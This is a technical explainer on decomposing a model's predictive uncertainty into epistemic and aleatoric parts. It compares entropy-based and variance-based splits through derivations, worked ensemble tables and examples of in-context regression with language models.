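# Splitting a language model's predictive uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts: entropy and variance compared

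## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why separate them?

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty, from *alea*, the Latin word for a die, comes from noise in the outcome itself, which even a perfect model could not predict with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from what the model has not learned. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

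Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin and a word. No one can predict a fair coin flip with better than 50% accuracy. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail also has a 50% chance of being right, but can look the word up and learn that it means head. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because more information can remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric.

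### A language model guesses a number

Most predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, in which a language model receives a prompt with 15 pairs of numbers, one pair to a line. Each pair has an input and an output, such as x = −0.7 with 4.9, or x = 4.8 with −1.6. A final line has only an input, and the model has to predict the output. The outputs were generated by the rule y = 3 − x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, but the prompt doesn't mention this rule. The example inputs cluster around 1, nearly all of them between −3 and 5, but the researchers asked the model about inputs from −15 to 15.

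Predicting a number like this is called regression, while predicting a label is called classification. The model learns about the task only from the prompt, while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Language models are surprisingly good at it. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 49 points from random curves. As the points accumulated, the models' errors generally came close to those of a standard statistical method that was given the right family of curves. In a test on real data, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, asked seven frontier models to predict chemical properties. With 30 example molecules in the prompt, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, beat all eight classical methods trained on the same molecules.

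In the number task, the query x = 0.2 has examples on both sides. The rule gives 2.8, but because of the noise, about a third of outputs will miss that by more than 2. At x = −14, the rule gives 17 and the noise is the same, but there are no examples nearby, so the model has to guess how the pattern continues.

A statistician who knew that the rule was a straight line, and how large the noise was, could roughly quantify this. With fifteen examples, they could estimate the line's height at x = 0.2 to within about 0.6 (one standard deviation). At x = −14 the figure is about 3.9, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance from the examples. Sixty examples would halve both figures but leave the noise at 2. So the uncertainty at 0.2 is nearly all aleatoric, while at −14 most of it is epistemic.

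The language model's task is harder than the statistician's, because the model is not told that the rule is a line. Jayasekera and colleagues still found a similar pattern in their estimates for Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. The epistemic part was smallest near the examples and grew with distance from them, while the aleatoric part hardly changed. They also tried heteroscedastic noise, which varies in size from one input to another. The examples fell into three clusters, two with a noise level of 0.1 and one with a level of 2, and the aleatoric estimate distinguished the low-noise regions from the high-noise one.

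### Parameters, posteriors and ensembles

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers for one input. This is a short list when the answer is a label and a curve when the answer is a number. A language model does not output the curve directly. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that recovering it normally requires repeatedly sampling answers to the same prompt.

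Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes one more ingredient, the parameter, written θ. This is the unknown quantity that would fix the outcome's distribution if somebody knew it. In the number task θ consists of the slope and height of the line and the size of the noise. Fifteen noisy examples do not reveal θ, but they make some values more plausible than others. The probability distribution over θ after seeing the data $\mathcal{D}$ is the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$. The predictive distribution for a new input $x^*$ then averages over it:

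$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

The predictive distribution averages the predictions of every candidate θ, weighted by how plausible each candidate is. The total uncertainty is the spread of this distribution.

The averaging destroys the information needed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that at x = −14 the posterior has only two candidates left, equally plausible, one predicting exactly 13 and the other exactly 21. The uncertainty is then purely epistemic. If instead only one candidate is left, and it predicts 13 or 21 with equal probability, the uncertainty is purely aleatoric. The predictive distribution is the same in both cases, half on 13 and half on 21. To tell them apart, we need a second-order distribution (a probability distribution over predictive distributions), which the posterior provides.

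The exact posterior can be computed only for the smallest neural networks. A common substitute is an ensemble of several models, or variants of one model, whose predictions researchers compare and average. Where the predictions differ, the data do not determine the answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys dozens of ways to build an ensemble. In-context learning is harder to handle because a language model reading a prompt has no θ that anyone can inspect or sample directly.

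The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists nine schools of thought on what the words mean, some of which contradict each other.

### Two measures of spread

So far "spread" has been a loose word. Variance and entropy are two ways to make it exact.

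Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If an output is 1 or 5 with equal chance, the mean is 3, each value lies 2 away from it, and the variance is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2.

Entropy looks at the probabilities and ignores the values:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For a fair coin this is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero. So does its variance, and the two measures often move together, but they need not:

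| Possible outcomes | Entropy (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 5, equally likely | 0.69 | 4 |
| 1 or 101, equally likely | 0.69 | 2,500 |

The last two rows have the same entropy because both are coin tosses. This makes sense for a yes-or-no question, since there is no numerical distance between "yes" and "no", but it is odd for a house price or a drug dose, where being wrong by 100 is usually worse than being wrong by 4.

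Outputs that vary continuously need differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density. Unlike the discrete version, it depends on how far apart the possible values are. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it equals ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is about 2.11 nats when σ is 2 and −0.88 nats when σ is 0.1. A negative amount of uncertainty is strange, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that differential entropy cannot itself be a variance because it can be negative. The value also depends on the unit. Switching from centimetres to millimetres adds ln 10, about 2.3 nats, to the entropy of every prediction. Variance changes with the unit too, here by a factor of 100, but it is never negative.

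### What the split is good for

Someone who must answer now and can't learn more may not care where the uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant this, and note that Bayesians often use the point to defend a single probability. The source starts to matter once the person can decline to answer, wait or gather information.

The clearest case for separating them is active learning, where a system chooses which inputs to have labelled next. Choosing those with the highest total uncertainty can waste money on labels for inputs that are merely noisy. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, using a wavy curve with heteroscedastic noise and 750 training points, most of them bunched in three places. Epistemic uncertainty was high in the gaps between the bunches, but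 total uncertainty did not pick them out. They then used each measure to choose new data for 150 rounds and scored the resulting models by the log-likelihood of fresh test data, where higher is better. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave better scores on the wavy curve (−1.79 against −1.92) and, by a wider margin, on a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57). On a third task the scores were about equal because total and epistemic uncertainty happened to rise in the same places, so the separation helps only when noise and ignorance are high for different inputs.

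The same distinction matters for exploration. Jayasekera and colleagues had language models play a game with five buttons, each paying out with a fixed unknown probability. The player picks the button with the highest sum of estimated payout and a bonus for uncertainty. In one version, the best button pays out 80% of the time and the others 60%. A yes-or-no payout with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so the best button has a variance of 0.16 and the others 0.24. A bonus for total variance therefore keeps favouring the worse buttons however often the player has tried them, whereas a bonus for epistemic variance shrinks with repeated presses. With the smaller of the two bonus weights they tried, Qwen2.5-14B never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in three of ten runs using total variance, and in none using epistemic variance. But when the best button paid out 70% of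 the time and the others 50%, using total variance lost less reward on average (0.035 per press against 0.068), although its worst runs were still worse.

Separating the two also helps with abstention, where a model declines to answer. If a question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user meant, and if the model lacks knowledge, it should look something up or ask for more examples. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for not distinguishing these situations. Jayasekera and colleagues ran a small test on 60 computer-science questions, dropping the tenth with the highest uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3% when they dropped by total uncertainty and to 85.2% when they dropped by aleatoric uncertainty. The two results differ by only one of the 54 remaining questions, so the test is more an illustration of the idea than evidence for it.

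The amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the amount of data. Kendall and Gal (2017) argued in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that large image datasets remove most of it, and that what remains is mainly useful for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. A prompt with 15 examples provides far less data, so much more epistemic uncertainty can remain.

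### Where the two formulas came from

The entropy formula began as a rule for choosing data. The idea of choosing the experiment expected to give the most information goes back to Dennis Lindley in 1956, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. It required the entropy of the posterior, which is hard to compute when θ has many dimensions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) rearranged the expression in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* so that it needed only entropies of the outcome. Their score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each candidate θ gives a confident prediction, which can happen only if the candidates disagree. They used the score to choose the next question to ask, and it later became the standard entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty.

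The variance formula came into deep learning through computer vision. Kendall and Gal had networks estimate the distance to every point in an image, then added the disagreement among the sampled networks to the noise each network predicted. For classification, they used entropy. In the same year, Depeweg and colleagues gave both the variance and entropy formulas for a single regression model and noted that variance has the drawback of squared units.

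For these historical reasons, researchers still mostly use entropy for labels and variance for numbers, and *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls variance standard for regression. But the mathematics doesn't require this split. Jayasekera and colleagues applied both formulas to their 15-pair task and plotted both results. Anyone with a regression task can do the same and get two "epistemic" numbers and two "aleatoric" numbers for every prediction. Do the two formulas agree on which predictions are uncertain because of noise and which because of ignorance?

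## How do entropy and variance each split the total?

Both formulas apply a measure of spread to the predictive distribution to get the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the spread that would remain, on average, if we learned the true θ. Subtracting it from the total gives the epistemic part, which is the average amount of spread that learning θ would remove. The formulas differ only in their measure of spread, which is entropy in one and variance in the other.

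The equations below leave out the input and the data because both stay fixed. Here $p(\theta)$ is the posterior, $p(y)$ is the predictive distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over the posterior.

### Splitting the variance

Each candidate θ makes its own prediction, with a mean $m(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]$ and a variance $\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)$. The law of total variance connects these to the variance of the predictive distribution:

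$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(m(\theta))}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the noise each candidate predicts, averaged over the candidates. The epistemic term is how much the candidates' mean predictions differ from one another.

The proof takes a few lines. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For a single candidate, rearranging this gives

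$$\mathbb{E}[y^2 \mid \theta] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta) + m(\theta)^2$$

Now average both sides over θ:

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[m(\theta)^2]$$

Subtracting the square of the overall mean from both sides turns the left side into Var(y). The overall mean is also the average of the candidates' means, so on the right $\mathbb{E}_\theta[m(\theta)^2]$ minus the square of the overall mean is the variance of $m(\theta)$, which completes the proof.

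A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the law from the same formula for the variance, a derivation the lecturer calls "not insightful". A regression textbook from UC Davis gives a more intuitive argument based on the Pythagorean theorem. An outcome's distance from the overall mean is the sum of the noise $y - m(\theta)$ and the candidate's offset $m(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[y]$. The noise averages to zero whichever candidate is right, so the two pieces are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities behave like the perpendicular sides of a right triangle, so their squared lengths add up.

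Depeweg and colleagues advise taking square roots when squared units are inconvenient. This gives standard deviations, which are in the units of the output, but the two parts no longer sum to the total. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the candidates' means have one of 4, the total standard deviation is 5.

The formula gives different splits for the two cases from the previous section that had the same predictive distribution, half on 13 and half on 21. In both cases, the mean is 17 and the total variance is 16. When one candidate puts all its probability on 13 and the other puts all of its on 21, the average noise is zero and the means have a variance of 16, so all the variance is epistemic. When a single candidate puts half its probability on each number, all the variance is aleatoric.

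The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Law of total variance* states one condition, that the outcome has finite variance. Short prompts can violate this condition. Suppose a statistician fits a straight line to only four points without knowing the size of the noise. Under the usual uninformative prior, the predictive distribution is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, although its entropy is finite.

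### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the predictive distribution is the average of −ln p(y), which is large for outcomes that the model considered unlikely. To bring in θ, write this quantity as a sum:

$$-\ln p(y) = -\ln p(y \mid \theta) + \ln \frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y)}$$

The equation holds for any θ, because the two logarithms of $p(y \mid \theta)$ cancel. Now draw θ from the posterior, draw y from that candidate's prediction, and average everything. Drawing in two stages like this produces outcomes distributed as p(y), so the left side averages to H(y). The first term on the right averages to the expected entropy of a single candidate's prediction. The average of the second term is called the mutual information between y and θ, written I(y; θ). So

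$$\underbrace{H(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The same derivation works for labels and for numbers, with sums in one case and integrals in the other.

It is not obvious from the equation that mutual information measures ignorance. To see why it does, we need the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a standard measure of how much one distribution p differs from another distribution q:

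$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The divergence of p from q is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, the average of ln(q/p) under p is never more than the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero. Swapping p and q can change the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51 nats, but the reverse divergence is 0.37 nats.

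Mutual information is an average KL divergence, and there are two ways to see it as one. The first comes straight from the derivation. For a fixed θ, the average of $\ln [p(y \mid \theta)/p(y)]$ is the divergence of that candidate's prediction from the averaged prediction, so

$$I(y;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y \mid \theta) \,\|\, p(y))\big]$$

On this reading, the epistemic term measures disagreement among the candidates. It is zero if they all make the same prediction, however noisy, and grows as their predictions move away from their average.

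The second reading uses Bayes' rule, by which $p(y \mid \theta)/p(y)$ equals $p(\theta \mid y)/p(\theta)$. Substituting this and averaging over y gives

$$I(y;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\theta \mid y) \,\|\, p(\theta))\big]$$

Here the divergence is between our beliefs about θ after seeing the outcome and our current beliefs. The epistemic term is therefore the expected information gain about θ from observing one outcome at this input. Houlsby and colleagues' rearrangement was possible because the two expressions are equal.

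In the example with 13 and 21, the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With two candidates that each put all their probability on a different number, the expected entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.69 nats, because one observation would show which candidate is right. With a single candidate that splits its probability evenly between the two numbers, the expected entropy is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero, because we would learn nothing about θ from an observation.

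Mutual information can help detect unusual or adversarial inputs as well as choose data. Jayasekera and colleagues connect this use to the disagreement reading, since models that fit the same data may still differ on such inputs. Under the information-gain reading, mutual information can't exceed the existing uncertainty about θ, so for an ensemble of four equally weighted models it is at most ln 4, about 1.39 nats.

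### The same split under two penalties

The two formulas look alike because they are the same calculation with different penalties for a wrong prediction. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains this for yes-or-no outcomes, and the reasoning also applies to numerical outcomes.

A forecaster makes a prediction and receives a penalty that depends on the outcome. The total uncertainty is the lowest average penalty the forecaster can achieve with what they know now. The aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest average penalty they could achieve if they learned θ before predicting. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is how much learning θ would reduce the average penalty.

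Suppose the forecaster predicts a single number and the penalty is the squared error. The best prediction is the mean of the predictive distribution, and the average penalty is then the distribution's variance. A forecaster who knew θ would predict $m(\theta)$ and incur an average penalty of $\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)$. Averaged over θ, this knowledge lowers the penalty by the variance of $m(\theta)$, which gives the variance formula.

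Now suppose the forecaster has to announce a whole distribution q, and the penalty is −ln q(y), known as the log loss. Announcing q costs on average

$$H(y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y) \,\|\, q)$$

The divergence is zero only if q is the predictive distribution, so the lowest expected log loss is $H(y)$. If θ were known, the lowest expected log loss would be $H(y \mid \theta)$. The average reduction is the mutual information between y and θ.

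The choice between the formulas depends partly on how the prediction will be used. If someone will use only a point prediction, and large errors are disproportionately worse than small ones, the variance split measures how much not knowing θ worsens their predictions. If they will use the whole distribution, knowing θ can help even when it doesn't change the mean, and mutual information includes that benefit.

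### Four models, two answers

An ensemble makes the difference concrete. Suppose four equally weighted models predict a length in centimetres, each with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve):

| Model | Mean | Variance | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 2.11 |
| Average | 10 | 2.5 | 1.77 |

In the variance split, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 2.5. The epistemic part is the variance of the means. They differ from their average by −2, 0, 0 and 2, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The total variance is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

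The aleatoric part of the entropy split is just as easy to compute, since it is the average of the last column, 1.77 nats. The total is harder because the predictive distribution is a Gaussian mixture, the average of four bell curves, and its entropy involves the logarithm of a sum, which has no closed form. The alternatives are to bound the entropy or to compute it numerically.

For an upper limit, use moment matching, which means replacing the mixture with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, here 10 and 4.5. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. To see this, call the mixture p and the matching Gaussian q. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of y, so its average depends only on the mean and variance, which p and q share. The average of −ln q under p is therefore H(q), and

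$$H(p) = H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \le H(q)$$

The matching Gaussian's entropy is ½ ln(2πe × 4.5), about 2.17 nats. Subtracting 1.77 nats gives an upper bound of about 0.405 nats on the mutual information.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) uses a known formula, based on how much each pair of bell curves overlaps, to get a lower limit on the total entropy. In this example the limit is 2.01, so the mutual information is at least 0.24. Numerical integration, which is easy for a single output, gives a total of 2.15 and a mutual information of 0.38. Moment matching comes close here because the mixture has one peak and looks much like a Gaussian. It would do worse if the models' predictions formed separate clusters with little probability in between.

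Some published formulas for this kind of ensemble compute something else under the same name. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, give a closed form for the epistemic entropy. It compares each model with a Gaussian whose mean and variance are the averages of the models' own, here 10 and 2.5. But the averaged variance leaves out the scatter of the means, so this Gaussian is narrower than the mixture. The average divergence from it is 0.51 nats, which is above the highest value that the mutual information could have. In general, for any distribution q,

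$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y \mid \theta) \,\|\, q)\big] = I(y;\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y) \,\|\, q)$$

so comparing the models with anything but their true average overstates the disagreement. The excess is 0.13 nats for the averaged Gaussian and 0.02 for the moment-matched one. Anyone comparing "epistemic entropy" across papers should check which reference distribution each paper used.

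In the example, models 2 and 3 both predict a mean of 10, but model 3 predicts four times as much noise variance. In the variance split, this difference adds nothing to the epistemic term, which depends only on the means. The entropy split counts the difference as disagreement, and this can change which of two inputs is rated more uncertain.

### Changing the units

The variance terms are in square centimetres and the entropy terms are in nats (dividing by 0.693 gives bits). If we multiply every output by a constant c, as when converting centimetres to millimetres, every distance from the mean is multiplied by |c|, so all three variances are multiplied by c².

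Entropy changes differently. Stretching a distribution by |c| divides its density by |c|, because the same probability now covers a wider range. That adds ln|c| to −ln p(y) for every outcome, and so adds ln|c| both to the total entropy and to the aleatoric entropy. The mutual information is the difference between them, so it stays the same. For the four models:

| Unit | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric entropy | Mutual information |
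|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | −2.84 | 0.38 |
| Centimetres | 2.5 | 2 | 1.77 | 0.38 |
| Millimetres | 250 | 200 | 4.07 | 0.38 |

With variance, the epistemic part can be reported as a share of the total, because changing the unit scales both parts by the same factor. The share here is 44% in any unit. With differential entropy, the share is 18% in centimetres, 9% in millimetres and −16% in metres, so it is meaningless. In the entropy split, only the mutual information itself can be compared across units.

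Mutual information also stays the same under some changes that are not simple rescalings. For example, it is the same whether a model predicts a price or the logarithm of that price, because each determines the other. The variances can change, however. Taking logarithms shrinks a given gap between two candidates more at high prices than at low ones, so the choice of scale can change which predictions have the largest epistemic variance.

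The negative number in the table is correct. A Gaussian's entropy is negative whenever 2πeσ² is less than 1, so when its variance is below 1/(2πe) ≈ 0.0585, or its standard deviation below about 0.24. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is zero nats when the interval is one unit wide, and any distribution more concentrated than that has negative entropy. Bülte and colleagues show negative values for an ensemble on a toy problem, and whether they count against the entropy formula depends on what we require of an uncertainty measure. The mutual information can't be negative because it is an average of KL divergences.

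The negative values disappear if we round the output. Rounding to steps of width Δ makes a continuous distribution discrete, and for small steps the discrete entropy is approximately the differential entropy minus ln Δ. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, rounding to two decimal places changes the entropy from −0.88 nats to about 3.72 nats. A language model that writes its answers to two decimal places has a discrete entropy.

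### Labels and tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy split applies directly to these probabilities. Variance can't be applied directly because it is calculated from differences between numbers, and tokens such as "tea" and "coffee" can't be subtracted from each other.

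Sale and colleagues get around this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Let $y_k$ be 1 if label k turns out to be the right one and 0 otherwise, and let $p_k$ be the probability that a candidate θ gives to label k. Given θ, $y_k$ has mean $p_k$ and variance $p_k(1 - p_k)$. Putting these into the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_k) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_k(1-p_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

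and adding up the terms for all the labels gives a single figure for the whole prediction. Suppose two equally weighted models predict the word after "She poured herself a cup of":

| Next word | Model A | Model B | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| coffee | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.40 | 0.18 |

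The total summed variance, 0.58, is the probability that two words drawn independently from the averaged distribution differ. The aleatoric part, 0.40, is the probability that they differ when both are drawn from the same model, chosen at random. For the same two models, the total entropy is 0.94 nats, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.22 is epistemic.

The separate terms can also be useful. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble to identify tumour types from body scans. For one patient's scan, the epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They point out that a doctor could then label more examples of only those two diseases, whereas a single overall figure wouldn't show which diseases to leave out.

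Mutual information also splits by label. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give an exact version and a simpler approximation, which shows how the two formulas are related:

$$I(y;\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of label k. For the drinks it gives 0.20, against an exact value of 0.22. So mutual information is roughly half the sum of the label-wise epistemic variances, with each one divided by the label's average probability.

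That division matters for rare labels. Suppose one model gives a label a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.019. The variance is 0.000081, the same as for two models that give probabilities of 0.491 and 0.509. But the first pair of probabilities differ by a factor of 19, while the second pair are nearly equal, and in the approximation the rare label contributes about 50 times as much as the common one. Toure and Stephens call the shrinking of the variance near zero "boundary suppression", and consider it a serious flaw when the rare label is a dangerous disease. The approximation is also inaccurate for small probabilities unless the models' predictions are close together, because it treats the entropy curve as a parabola around the average, and the curve bends too sharply there for a parabola to follow it far.

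A language model's answer usually has many tokens, and the probability of the whole answer shrinks exponentially with its length. To make long and short answers comparable, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) applies the variance split to the average probability of the answer's tokens. For the aleatoric part, it averages p(1 − p) over the tokens, where p is a token's probability.

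Label-wise variance, like entropy but unlike ordinary variance, does not depend on how far apart the answers are. If a model gives "5" and "6" a probability of 0.5 each, its label-wise variance is 0.5, the same as if the two answers were "5" and "500". To account for distance in a numerical task, we have to convert the answers to numbers and use ordinary variance. Ordered labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good" fall between unordered categories and numbers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) notes that people often code such labels as 1, 2 and 3 and compute an ordinary variance, which assumes without evidence that neighbouring labels are equally far apart.

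### Several outputs at once

If the output is a vector, such as a position with two coordinates, the law of total variance holds with covariance matrices in place of variances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Cov}(y \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{Cov}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta])$$

The diagonal entries give the split for each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries show how errors in different coordinates vary together. Suppose two equally plausible candidates predict the positions (0, 0) and (2, 2). The epistemic variance is 1 for each coordinate and the covariance is +1. If they predict (0, 2) and (2, 0) instead, the variances are the same but the covariance is −1. In both cases, learning one coordinate would determine the other, but this can't be seen from the two variances alone.

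To rank predictions by epistemic uncertainty, we need to reduce the matrix to one number. The usual choice is the sum of the diagonal, but that sum depends on the units if, for example, one output is in metres and another in kilograms. Mutual information is a single number for any number of outputs, and rescaling an output doesn't change it.

The label-wise figures fit the same scheme because their epistemic parts add up to the sum of the diagonal of the probabilities' covariance matrix. In the drinks example, the entry for tea and coffee is negative (−0.09) because the model that gives more probability to one gives less to the other. Toure and Stephens use such negative entries to find pairs of labels that a model confuses. In their medical application, they look for pairs in which one label is harmless and the other needs treatment.

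## When do the two formulas agree on a regression task, and when do they disagree?

For one common type of model, a short formula converts epistemic variance into mutual information. Suppose every candidate θ predicts a Gaussian with the same noise variance A, and the candidates' means also follow a Gaussian, with variance E. An outcome is then a Gaussian mean plus independent Gaussian noise, so the predictive distribution is a Gaussian with variance A + E. Its entropy is ½ ln(2πe(A + E)), while the entropy of each candidate's prediction is ½ ln(2πeA). Subtracting gives the mutual information:

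$$I(y;\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{E}{A}\right)$$

In the variance split, the epistemic part is E. Mutual information depends on the ratio of E to A, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged.

Jayasekera and colleagues derive this result for linear regression with known noise, and for Gaussian processes, a standard method for fitting flexible curves. It therefore applies to the statistician in the number task, where the noise variance is 4:

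| Query | E | A | Mutual information (nats) | E after one more example at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| x = −14 | 15.2 | 4 | 0.78 | 3.2 |

The last column relates the mutual information to the effect of one more example at the query. That example would divide the epistemic variance by 1 + E/A, and the mutual information is half the logarithm of this factor. A single example would remove most of the epistemic variance at x = −14 but hardly reduce it at x = 0.2.

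Both formulas give x = −14 the highest epistemic uncertainty. Its epistemic variance is 42 times as high as at x = 0.2, but its mutual information is only 18 times as high. When the epistemic variance E is small compared with the noise variance A, mutual information is about E/(2A), so the two measures grow in proportion. When E is large compared with A, multiplying it by four adds only about 0.69 nats to the mutual information.

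If A is the same at every input, both formulas rank the inputs identically, because ½ ln(1 + E/A) rises with E. This also holds for non-Gaussian means, as long as their distribution has the same shape at every input and only its width changes. Narrowing that distribution has the same effect on mutual information as widening the noise by the same factor, and extra noise can only make it harder to tell which candidate is right.

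The two formulas can produce the same ranking and still lead to different decisions. In the game with five buttons, for example, the decision depends on the size of the uncertainty bonus as well as the ranking.

A statistician who also has to estimate the noise from the 15 examples doesn't quite meet the conditions, because the candidates then differ in their noise as well as in their lines. Under the usual uninformative prior, this adds the same amount, about 0.04 nats, to the mutual information at every input, so the ranking of the inputs doesn't change. The addition is nearly half of the new total at x = 0.2 and about 5% at x = −14.

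### An upper bound from the law of total variance

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses the law of total variance to bound the mutual information when the means are not Gaussian. The candidates still have to be Gaussian with equal noise, but their means can have any distribution. The predictive distribution has variance A + E, so by the moment-matching argument from the previous section its entropy is at most ½ ln(2πe(A + E)), and

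$$I(y;\theta) \le \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

Under these conditions, an input with little epistemic variance relative to its noise must also have little mutual information. But an input can have little mutual information and still have large epistemic variance relative to its noise, for example when two models predict widely separated means.

The bound also equals −½ ln(1 − s), where s = E/(A + E) is the epistemic share of the total variance. In an informal note, *Decompositions into “Unexplained” and “Explained” Uncertainty*, Kirsch calls uncertainty "explained" if knowing θ would remove it. In these terms, the bound limits how much entropy θ can explain, given the share of the variance that it explains.

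It is easy to misapply the bound to an ensemble whose members predict different amounts of noise. The four-model ensemble in the previous section had an epistemic variance of 2 and an average noise variance of 2.5. Putting these into the formula gives 0.29 nats, but the true mutual information is 0.38. For Gaussian candidates with unequal noise, a valid bound needs a second term:

$$I(y;\theta) \le \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{E}{\bar A}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\Big(\ln \bar A - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\ln \mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)]\Big)$$

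where $\bar A$ is the average noise variance. The second term is zero if all the candidates have the same noise variance and positive otherwise. For the four models, it adds 0.11 nats, and the sum is the moment-matching bound of about 0.405 nats from the previous section.

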